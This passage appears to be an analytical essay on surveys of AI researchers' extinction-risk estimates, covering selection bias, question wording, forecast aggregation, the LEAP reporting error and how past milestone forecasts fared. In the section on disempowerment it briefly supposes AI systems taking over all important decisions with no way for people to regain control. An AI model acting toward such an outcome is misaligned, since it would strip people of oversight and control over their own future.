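Coxon resigned on September 8, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger considered the current danger low. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

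Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a figure of at least 10% and called it "ridiculously high". He said this in one of a series of videos collected by Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

### Why public estimates can't stand for colleagues' views

People who speak publicly about risk are self-selected, so their views may not represent those of their colleagues. A company might have 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 give extinction at least a 10% chance. If 5% of those 200 and 0.5% of the other 800 make a public statement, the public hears from ten worried researchers and four others. The worried group then makes up 71% of those who speak publicly, compared with 20% of all the company's researchers.

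In this example, worried people are ten times as likely to speak as their colleagues. Paul Christiano thought a ratio of about 1.5 was plausible for taking part in ESPAI. The ratio is probably much higher for public warnings, because people with nothing alarming to report have little reason to post about it or resign over it.

The selection also depends on who collects the statements and what the speakers do for a living. Palisade's videos were part of an effort by people worried about AI to reach the public, so unconcerned staff were unlikely to appear. Hubinger and Marks work on AI safety, and safety researchers gave higher estimates than others in Field's 2025 survey. The same people also tend to reappear. Nanda had signed the 2024 letter, and Christiano, who had warned about AI for years, backed Coxon by describing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control soon (Chivers, 2026,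 *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks also described what their colleagues believe. They know more about this than outsiders do, but their impressions come mainly from the people they talk to. Marks's remark about seniority may be true at Anthropic but not elsewhere. In ESPAI, people with at least 20 years in their field were somewhat less likely than others to give an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance.

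The table sets some public estimates beside confidential ones. The public figures other than Hubinger's and Nanda's come from Scribner.

| Source | Setting | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI respondents, 2023 | Confidential survey | Median of 5% or 10% for an extinction-level outcome, depending on the question |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Social media post | More than 10% that AI kills everyone within ten years |
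| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Video | At least 10% for extinction |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Public statement | 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | Television interview | 10–20% |
| Elon Musk, head of an AI company | Public statement | About 20% |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Social media post | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |

Most of the public estimates are above the survey median, but this doesn't show that people exaggerate in public. The speakers may come from the more worried part of the profession and be stating their real opinions. Between 38% and 51% of ESPAI respondents gave at least a 10% chance to something as bad as extinction, so Nanda's estimate would be unremarkable in the confidential data. Hubinger's is more unusual because of its ten-year limit. LeCun runs an AI company but doesn't give a high estimate. Hinton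 told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess".

To measure the effect of publicity, we would need the same people's answers in both settings.

### Bensinger's survey of safety researchers

In 2021 a dispute over public and private estimates of the risk led Rob Bensinger to survey people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Bensinger wrote to about 117 of them, at organizations including OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 (38%) replied. Respondents could leave out their affiliation, and Bensinger published the answers without names.

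The two main questions were about the chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. In the first, the cause was that humanity had done too little technical safety research. In the second, it was that AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. These figures include futures in which people survive but lose most of what they could have achieved, so they are not probabilities of extinction.

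In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like the survey's question about safety research. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organizations (58%) did. Bensinger pointed out that the field may have changed in the four years between. Still, Bensinger overestimated how many colleagues were worried despite working in this small community and often discussing the subject. That is a reason for caution about what Coxon and Marks report about their own colleagues.

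The results were still higher than most individual estimates published by people in the field. One commenter compared them with about 15 earlier figures and found only three that were higher. One possible explanation is that people lower their estimates when their names are attached. Another commenter recalled stating lower probabilities than usual when listeners seemed likely to dismiss high ones, and noticing this only afterward.

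Three earlier anonymous surveys had not produced high figures, which suggests that anonymity was not the main reason this one did. A similar survey of 75 people, run at about the same time, found a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Its question covered deliberate misuse of AI as well as accidents, which should have raised the answers. It also offered a list of probabilities to choose from, many below 10%, which may have lowered them.

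Bensinger suggested that the surveyor's identity could have affected the answers. The respondents knew who was asking, and many knew that Bensinger considered the risk high. Some might have adjusted their answers to please Bensinger, and others might have felt freer to give a high number. Anonymity can't fully prevent this, because respondents may want to please a surveyor who will never learn their names.

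Staff at MIRI, Bensinger's employer, also gave some of the highest answers. Of the 27 people who gave an affiliation, five worked there, and they averaged 80% on the question about AI systems not doing what was intended. Removing their answers lowers the overall mean from 40% to about 35%, so they account for only part of the gap between the two surveys.

In the published results, the 17 respondents who left out their affiliation averaged 45% on the same question, compared with about 37% for the 27 who gave one. This is consistent with people who hold alarming opinions preferring not to identify themselves or their employers, but chance could easily produce an eight-point gap between groups this small.

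### Incentives of the people who run surveys

AI Impacts ran ESPAI with money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund work on reducing risks from AI. This has led to the criticism that AI Impacts might want results that support its funders' views, and might subtly adjust the survey to get them.

In the *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts' Katja Grace agrees that funding is a reasonable concern in general but doubts that it matters here. Grace says money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to go out of its way to please anyone. Much of the money goes to respondents, to reduce non-response bias, and Grace argues that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on removing one bias only to introduce another for the funders' sake. Grace concedes that an organization that only wanted to look unbiased might do the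 same, but says that pleasing funders has played little part in the team's decisions.

The spending on respondents is a more convincing reply to the criticism than the ease of finding funding. Funding may be easy to find because donors who worry about AI risk value such surveys. Those donors could then influence which surveys exist and which questions they include, without anyone adjusting a result. A donor more interested in unemployment might have paid for a different questionnaire, which would have given journalists a different number to quote.

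Outsiders can check for cruder kinds of bias by looking for leading wording in the published questions and redoing the calculations, but they can't see which questions the survey team considered and dropped.

Other organizers have interests at least as strong. The president of MIRI co-wrote the study of the Harvard audience, and Anthropic surveyed its own staff about AI's future while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A mixed team would protect against bias better than asking each group to be neutral. If Grace and a prominent skeptic agreed on the questions and the analysis before seeing any answers, critics would find it much harder to blame the result on either of them.

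### Designs that could measure these incentives

Interviews can show that people feel pressure, but not how much it changes their answers. The experiments described so far varied payment, logos and reading material, but not what a respondent stood to lose by being candid. Several methods from other kinds of survey could help measure this effect.

The simplest way to test whether these incentives affect answers is to assign anonymity at random. Organizers could tell half of the participants that their names would appear beside their answers, and promise the others that nobody could link them to theirs. If 38% of the anonymous group and 28% of the named group gave extinction at least a 10% chance, being named would have lowered the share by ten percentage points. About 340 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Some people would quit on learning that their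 names would appear, so organizers should first ask everyone a few related questions and check whether those who quit were unusually worried or unconcerned. A milder version could compare an ordinary promise of confidentiality with a system in which even the organizers can't identify anyone.

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive opinion without requiring anyone to reveal theirs. Half of the participants see four harmless statements, such as "I reviewed a conference paper this year", and report only how many are true of them. The other half do the same, but also see the statement "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction." If the first half average 1.9 true statements and the second half 2.3, the difference of 0.4 implies that about 40% hold the sensitive view. Organizers can then compare this estimate with the answers of a separate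 group who were asked directly.

This method is less precise than a direct question because the harmless statements add random variation. If the counts typically vary by about one statement, splitting 2,700 people between the two lists would give a margin of error of about eight percentage points, compared with about two for a direct question to the same number of people. The method could reveal that half of the worried researchers were hiding their opinions, but it would probably miss smaller effects.

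The Bayesian truth serum pays people for honesty even when nobody can check their answers. Drazen Prelec, a psychologist and economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed it in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

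The average here is a geometric mean, found by multiplying n predictions together and taking the nth root. People earn points for accurate predictions, which gives them a reason to predict honestly.

To see why honesty is rewarded, suppose the question is whether AI has at least a 10% chance of causing extinction. Everyone knows that either 60% of the field privately thinks yes (a worried field) or 20% does (a calm field), and considers the two equally likely. People who think yes can treat their own opinion as evidence about the field, because they were three times as likely to hold it in a worried field as in a calm one. They therefore put the chance of a worried field at 75% and predict that 50% will say yes (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%). By the same reasoning, people who think no put the chance of a worried field at one-third and predict that 33% will say yes.

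If the field is worried and everyone is honest, 60% say yes, but the average prediction of that share is 42.5%. The score for yes is therefore ln(0.60 / 0.425), or 0.34. The table gives the other scores and the average score each person would expect before learning whether the field is worried.

| Answer | Score in a worried field | Score in a calm field | Expected by someone who thinks yes | Expected by someone who thinks no |
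|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| No | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

Each person expects to score best by telling the truth, even if they don't think their answer is the most popular. Someone who believes the answer is yes and predicts an even split still expects a higher score from saying yes, because they think others will underestimate how common that answer is.

This method works only if respondents expect others to answer honestly and trust that the scoring rewards honesty, since few will check the mathematics. The payment also has to outweigh whatever they fear losing. A $50 bonus might get someone to think for another minute, but an employee won't risk a career for it, so the method would need to be combined with strong anonymity.

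All of these methods are meant to reveal what people believe, so they would miss an incentive that had already changed those beliefs. A study could test for such a change using hiring dates, which come close to assigning large stock gains at random. Employees who join an AI company just before its valuation jumps can gain far more than similar people who join just after. If the two groups gave similar anonymous estimates of risk when they were hired but different ones a year later, the stock would be a likely cause. The company would have to reveal who was hired when, or let an outside team match hiring dates to answers without seeing names.

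## How question wording and answer format change the numbers

Researchers who answer honestly can still give very different numbers depending on how a survey asks a question. ESPAI can measure this effect because it assigns question wordings to respondents at random.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

In 2023, half of the respondents who forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) stated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with a settled view would give the same forecast either way. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of being feasible within 20 years should answer "20 years" for 50% in the first version and "50%" for 20 years in the second.

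Grace and colleagues found that the first group's forecast reached a 50% probability after 17 years (2040, counting from 2023) and the second group's after 34 years (2057). The well-known date of 2047 comes from combining the two groups.

The answers people typed in show the same pattern. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists them in a reanalysis of the 2023 data.

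| Group that gave years | Median answer | Group that gave probabilities | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | Chance within 10 years | 10% |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | Chance within 40 years | 50% |

The forecasts of the group that gave probabilities took twice as long to reach 10% (10 years instead of 5) and 50% (40 years instead of 20). The effect also appears for single occupations. Respondents who gave the chance that machines could fully take over the job of retail salesperson by 2043 gave a median of 50%. Among those who instead gave the year when that chance would reach 50%, only about 15% answered 2043 or later.

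Grace and colleagues found the same effect in 2016 and 2022 but don't explain it. The list of years may suggest an answer. Someone with no firm opinion who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may take them as a sensible range and spread the probabilities across it. Someone who has to name a year starts from the present and may not count far ahead. AI Impacts could test this by offering one group 5, 10 and 20 years and another group 20, 40 and 80.

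A few respondents misunderstood the format. Grace and colleagues dropped 555 answers, from 206 people, that gave lower probabilities for later dates, which is inconsistent because anything feasible within 10 years is also feasible within 20. They dropped another 117 answers whose three probabilities added up to 100%, from people who had made the first mistake elsewhere and had apparently divided 100% among the three dates. These mistakes are too rare among the nearly 17,800 answers to the timing questions to explain the gap between 17 and 34 years.

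The format matters much less for changes over time, because each round used both versions. Among people who gave years, the forecast time to a 50% chance of HLMI fell by about 12 years between 2022 and 2023, give or take roughly five. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Researchers clearly came to expect HLMI sooner, although we can't tell from the survey whether their new date was 2040 or 2057.

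### Tasks and occupations

Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecast date far more. The definitions of HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) are nearly the same, except that HLMI requires machines that can do every task and FAOL requires machines that can do every occupation.

| Year of even odds | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

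The 2023 dates for HLMI and FAOL are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks and machines that can do every task should therefore be able, or nearly able, to do every occupation. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 26 years later. The FAOL change could be partly chance, because the dates in those rounds rest on only 97 and 202 answers, compared with 774 in 2023.

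The gap is much smaller for early dates. The 2023 forecasts gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. Respondents seem to roughly agree on how soon such machines could conceivably arrive but disagree about how long the hardest cases might take.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point to two differences between the questions besides the words "tasks" and "occupations". First, only the preamble to the HLMI question included the instruction to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People forecasting FAOL could therefore allow for wars, economic collapse or a ban on AI research, any of which would push the date back.

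The preamble is unlikely to account for the whole gap. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the forecast for FAOL reached 20% in 2051, by which time the forecast for HLMI had already passed 50%. For the preamble alone to explain that difference, respondents would have to see at least a 60% chance of a disruption before 2051 that prevented full automation, since a 40% chance of avoiding one would reduce 50% to 20%. Some researchers may be that pessimistic, but it would be a strange view for the typical one.

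The second difference is that respondents answered the FAOL question after considering specific jobs. They first estimated when machines could take over four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named a job they thought would be among the last to be taken over and estimated a date for it too. Machines can't do every occupation until they can do the last one, so these respondents had a relevant, difficult case fresh in their minds. Nothing prompted the people forecasting HLMI to think of the hardest task, so they may have pictured typical tasks, even though the definition covers every task.

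Question order may not be the full explanation either. In Grace and colleagues' chart of the 2023 forecasts, the dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers are both later than the date for HLMI, although HLMI would cover every task in both jobs. Respondents forecast these two occupations before they had to name the last occupation to be automated, so the word "occupation" may itself lead to later dates. Perhaps people imagine a whole career of responsibility and judgment instead of a list of separate tasks. AI Impacts could test this by using the same preamble for the HLMI and FAOL questions and removing the four occupations for a random half of the FAOL group.

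A third estimate is closer to the HLMI date than to the FAOL date. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the progress needed to reach human-level performance had occurred in that time. If 40% of that progress took ten years, all of it would take 25, leaving 15. Grace and colleagues report a median projection of 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. But this projection assumes constant progress, and it describes when one area would reach human level, whereas HLMI requires machines to match people at everything.

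Articles that give a date from the survey usually give only the earlier one, for HLMI, and leave out the FAOL date, which is 69 years later. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the preprint and found seven that gave at least one of the dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the FAOL date.

### From three answers to one curve

Whichever version respondents receive, they give only three points, and the analysts fill in the years between with a gamma distribution. Two numbers determine each person's curve: its shape and its scale, which stretches it over more or fewer years. If the person's points are probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ at times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the analysts pick the curve F that makes this total as small as possible:

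[p₁ − F(t₁)]² + [p₂ − F(t₂)]² + [p₃ − F(t₃)]²

A respondent who gives the median answers in years from the earlier table assigns a 10% chance after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 50. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years fits these answers closely, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those times. The analysts then average all respondents' curves, year by year, to get the published forecast.

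A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski found that at least 15% of the fits were very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave more than 99.9%. The fitting formula contributes to this problem because it gives a five-point error the same weight near 99% as near 50%, although moving from 94% to 99% changes the odds far more than moving from 50% to 55%.

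The wording of the question affects the average forecast far more than the choice of curve does. Adamczewski tried a different measure of error, other standard families of curves, and a more flexible kind that passes through all three points. None of these changed the average much, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

| Choice | Effect on the date of even odds |
|---|---|
| Occupations instead of tasks | 69 years later |
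| Probabilities instead of years, for HLMI | 17 years later |
| A different family of curves | Almost none |
| Median instead of mean across respondents | Small, but larger at other probabilities |

The last row concerns how the analysts combine people's answers. They can't simply average the years respondents give, because some write "never", which the analysts enter as 100 million years. These entries raise the mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI to about 1,300 years, compared with a median of 20. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because no answer can exceed 100%.

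Another option is to take the median respondent's probability at each year. Adamczewski found that the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it, so the median gives less chance of very early or very late arrival. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

Neither kind of average describes a typical researcher's FAOL forecast. Around 2080 and 2100, individual forecasts cluster near 0% and near 100%, so an average close to 50% comes mostly from combining people who think full automation by that date is almost impossible with people who think it is almost certain. HLMI forecasts also vary widely but split less sharply.

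An alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to answers near 0% or 100%. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. The method doesn't work on the ESPAI data because so many people answer 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the result regardless of the others. It also makes sense only if someone who says 0.1% can tell that apart from 1%.

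Adamczewski's main proposal is to merge the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, so that people can't quote only the date that suits them. The merged forecast, using medians, gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. It also shows how much respondents disagree. For 2048, the middle half range from 1% to 60%.

Showing the range is a clear improvement, but merging the two questions is harder to justify. Averaging helps when errors are in opposite directions, and there is no reason to think that one wording produces dates that are too early by about as much as the other's are too late. If either wording is misleading, the merged date is worse than the date from the better question. Adamczewski replies that the original analysts already merge forecasts given as years with forecasts given as probabilities, which are 17 years apart. This is a fair point, but it equally supports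 reporting all the versions separately.

### Three questions about extinction

Each of ESPAI's three direct questions about risk began "What probability do you put on" and asked about an extinction-level outcome. They differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit.

| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
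| "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues describe these shares in one passage as people who gave more than 10%, but in their abstract and a chart as people who gave at least 10%. The second description must be right, because if 51% had given more than 10% in the middle row, the median would be above 10%.

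Answers to the third question, which has a 100-year limit, were lower than answers to the first. They should be, because any catastrophe within 100 years also counts as a catastrophe at any time.

The question about losing control goes the wrong way. If people fail to control an advanced AI system and it wipes them out, then AI advances have caused human extinction. The first question covers this case and others besides, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus. Its probability therefore can't be lower:

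P(extinction-level outcome from AI) = P(from loss of control) + P(from other AI causes)

A single respondent who answered 5% to the first question and 10% to the second would imply that other causes have a probability of −5%. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Individual respondents weren't necessarily inconsistent, because each saw only one of the three versions. The medians make the difference between groups look bigger than it is. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more was 47% in one group and 51% in the other, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. Part of that difference could be chance. If the true shares were equal, two groups of this size would still differ by four percentage points or more about one time in ten.

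But even equal shares would be surprising, because they would mean that researchers see almost no danger except from losing control. In the same survey, 73% said that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Consistent respondents should have given clearly lower answers to the question about losing control, but the answers were slightly higher. The 2022 round also had medians of 5% and 10%, although only about 150 people answered each version.

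Naming a cause probably makes a catastrophe easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely. Some respondents may also have misread the longer question and estimated the chance of a catastrophe if people did lose control. Both explanations suggest that many researchers work out a probability on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

The five-outcome question about HLMI raises a similar puzzle. Its "extremely bad" category should contain nearly every extinction-level outcome, and the question assumes that HLMI exists, which ought to raise the risk. Yet the mean answer was 9%, compared with 16.2% on the most general direct question. Here the comparison is between answers from the same people, because everyone who reached a direct question had already answered the five-outcome one. They may have given a lower number on the five-outcome question because they also had to assign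 probability to four other outcomes. Some may also be able to imagine a permanent loss of human power that isn't extremely bad.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts sees the versions together as evidence that the result is robust, because every median was 5% or 10%. Grace also argues that researchers who give at least 5% to a narrow version of the risk must give at least 5% to the broad one. This assumes that researchers answer consistently, which the responses to the question about losing control cast doubt on. But Grace's conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption, because the median answer to the broad question was itself 5%.

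Some changes in wording make no visible difference. AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, and gave half of the respondents an extra example of such research, on measuring and reducing biases in AI models. The two groups' priorities were almost identical across 1,329 answers. Respondents answered on a scale from "much less" to "much more", which may be easier than inventing a probability.

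### What "disempowerment" adds

AI Impacts included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to cover futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. For example, AI systems might make all important decisions, with no way for people to ever regain control. The difference between this and extinction hardly matters for many decisions, because both would be irreversible disasters.

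ESPAI asks about extinction and disempowerment together and has no version about extinction alone, so anyone who quotes the answers as a risk of extinction is also counting disempowerment. A respondent who says 5% might mean 4% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse. Grace suspects that extinction is the smaller part, partly because AI researchers often seem more concerned about other disasters.

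Respondents also have to decide what counts as disempowerment. "Permanent" and "severe" rule out a recession or a bad government, but people could reasonably disagree about whether to count a future in which machines do all the work and humans live comfortably without influence. Two researchers who both expect that future could answer 0% and 90%. As Grace points out, "extinction" and "disempowerment" may also bring different causes to mind, the first suggesting weapons and pandemics and the second a gradual handover to machines. Randomly assigning a third of respondents to a question about extinction, a third to one about disempowerment, and a third to one that includes both terms would show how much the longer phrase adds to the estimates.

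### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest format effect on record comes from a survey of the public. Karger and colleagues (2023) surveyed college graduates in addition to running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters forecast the same risks. According to Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, the graduates' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered as a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X".

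The first answer (5%) is 750,000 times as large as the second (1 in 15 million), a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude. Grace and colleagues describe a gap of the same size for risks from AI. One of the examples was the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, so the median respondent who saw it rated human extinction as 50 times less likely than that.

The examples and the answer format changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. The examples may have reminded people how small a probability can be, or given them a number to start from. The format may have mattered because people who answer in percentages tend to use whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%. In the "1 in X" format, they can make a risk ten times smaller by adding a zero.

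Neither percentages nor "1 in X" answers are clearly more accurate. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that "1 in X" figures with different denominators can mislead. Some readers think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. A respondent with the same confusion could enter a larger X to express more worry. But percentages are awkward for risks below 1% because they need decimals. The article recommends giving a risk in more than one form, such as both 5% and 5 out of 100.

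Grace gives several reasons to doubt that AI researchers are equally sensitive to format, which would make ESPAI's 5% a poor measure of how likely they think extinction is. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to type a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and it is hard to believe that these were all attempts to express tiny numbers. People who had thought a lot about AI's social impacts have had more opportunity to compare extinction risk from AI with other rare dangers, yet their answers were similar to or higher than everyone else's. As of October 2025, Grace knew of only one observation of the effect, and adds that the lower answers wouldn't necessarily be more reliable.

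The first two replies are good arguments against the idea that researchers have a tiny number in mind and express it badly, but they don't count against the possibility that many researchers have no number in mind at all. Someone who forms an estimate only when answering a survey could sincerely say 5% in one format and 1 in a million in another. The wording effects within ESPAI suggest that this happens to some extent, though the differences there are far smaller.

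An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, was also surprised by the size of the effect. In a personal comment under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the employee argued that it probably affected tournament participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but it rests on judgment rather than measurement. The employee added that there had been very little research on how forecasters handle low probabilities and that the institute had begun a project on it.

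AI Impacts could settle the question for AI researchers by randomly assigning respondents to four groups that answer in percentages or as "1 in X", each with or without examples. The examples should include common events as well as rare ones, so that they don't all suggest small numbers. If the effect is anywhere near as large as it was among college graduates, a hundred people in each group would be plenty.

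### The LEAP reporting error

Even a clear question can mislead readers if the organizers report it as a different one, as happened in 2025 with LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes the first wave of LEAP, which presented three scenarios for AI progress at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer. Respondents estimated "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress, rather than the probability of each scenario.

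This is an intersubjective question, meaning that other people's opinions settle it. The format lets the institute reward accurate forecasts even if reasonable people disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, because the panel's votes will be easy to count.

In November 2025 the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. Those figures were the average shares of the vote that experts predicted for each scenario. On November 20 Bouchard, who had already criticized the scenarios, objected that a share of the vote is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

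Suppose a panelist believes that rapid progress has probability p. If it happens, a share a of the panel will choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, a share b will still choose it. The average share the panelist should expect is

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If the panelist expects everyone to judge correctly, a is 100%, b is 0% and the expected share equals p. But panels disagree, and if a is 80% and b is 20%, someone who gives rapid progress only a 5% chance should expect 23% of the panel to choose it (5% × 80% + 95% × 20%). An answer of 23% could therefore come from someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance or someone who gives it a 5% chance.

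One of the report's authors replied to Bouchard and agreed to add a different qualification. Panelists choose the scenario that fits best, so a vote for "rapid" doesn't mean that everything in the description has come true. The author still defended presenting the shares as probabilities, arguing that a crowd's judgment can stand in for an outcome that is hard to verify.

The blogger titotal then persuaded the institute that the objection was correct. By December 2 the institute had changed both the report and its online announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. A few days later titotal published a full explanation of the error.

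The new wording describes the question accurately, but we still can't tell from the answers what the panelists believed about AI. Some of them may have made the same mistake as the report and given the probability of each scenario. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted doing this. The 23% therefore combines answers to two different questions in unknown proportions.

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and no option describes AI progress stalling. Bouchard argued that this could lead respondents to treat a good deal of progress as the minimum. The report's author answered that the question was meant to cover the middle of the range, that "best matching" leaves room for slower or faster futures, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.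 These replies explain the design, but to find out whether it affected the answers, the institute would need to show different sets of scenarios to randomly assigned groups. The author said that LEAP was running framing experiments and would publish them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) describes a later wave that asked about the rapid scenario differently, by having panelists forecast when it would arrive. These forecasts are much closer to what readers of the original announcement thought they were being told.

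## How well researcher surveys have predicted AI progress

ESPAI asks when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry and writing history essays, as well as when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. AI can now do some of these tasks, and the forecast dates for others have passed, so we can check how accurate those forecasts were.

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast means finding the year by which respondents as a group gave AI a 50% chance of doing the task, checking how the survey defined success, and identifying the first AI system that met that definition. Each step involves choices that can change the result.

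How accurate the forecasts look depends partly on how analysts combine the answers. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the 2016 and 2022 surveys using the median answer to each question. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and took the median of the curves' parameters. For the 2016 survey, the two methods give 2019 and mid-2021 for winning at poker, 2026 and late 2033 for beating professionals at every Atari game, and 2046 and 2059 for writing a bestselling novel. The AI Pluribus beat top poker players in July 2019, so the poker forecast was either exactly right or two years too late.

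ESPAI respondents predict when a task will be feasible, which may be earlier than when anyone does it. Grace and colleagues told them to count a task as feasible once a top lab could get AI to do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. The first public success therefore shows only that the task was feasible by that date.

When an AI milestone hasn't been reached, it can be hard to tell whether it was infeasible or whether nobody with enough resources had tried. For example, by 2022 no program had beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds in the annual competition. Zhang and colleagues point out that university teams with little computing power had won most of the contests between programs, so a large company might have succeeded had it tried. The competition's organizers, however, thought the task was beyond current methods. Zhang and colleagues avoided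 this problem in their own 2019 survey by asking when each milestone would be "achieved and made public".

### Forecasts and outcomes

The table compares forecasts and outcomes for 14 milestones. The 2016 and 2022 forecasts are the median answers that Alexander lists, and the 2023 forecasts are combined forecasts from Grace and colleagues.

| Milestone | Year of even odds (survey) | Outcome | Evidence |
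|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 (2016), 2027 (2022) | Reached in 2019 | Pluribus beat top players |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 (2016), 2025 (2022) | Reached in 2021 | Alexander's grading |
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2021 (2016), 2026 (2022) | Reached in 2022 | Alexander's grading |
| Write a high-grade history essay | 2023 (2016), 2025 (2022) | Reached in 2023 | Alexander's grading |
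| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 (2016), 2025 (2022) | Not reached by 2023 | AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on one server |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 (2016), 2024 (2022) | Not reached by 2023 | People were still winning |
| Beat professionals at every Atari game | 2026 (2016), 2027 (2022) | Disputed | Graders disagree about Agent57, a system from 2020 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 2021 (2016), 2027 (2022) | Not reached by 2023 | Alexander's grading |
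| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 (2016), 2027 (2022) | Reached by 2026 | AI solved far harder problems in 2026 |
| Routinely produce publishable theorems | 2066 (2016), 2037 (2022), 2045 (2023) | Mostly reached by 2026 | Proofs of famous conjectures |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem | 2050 (2023) | Reached in 2026, on most readings | Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs |
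| Fine-tune a language model | By 2028 (2023) | Probably feasible by 2026 | AI writes most code at a leading lab |
| Find and patch a security flaw in popular software | By 2033 (2023) | Probably feasible by 2026 | AI finds many such flaws |
| Do a truck driver's whole job | About 2035 (2023) | Not yet due | Driverless cars work in cities |

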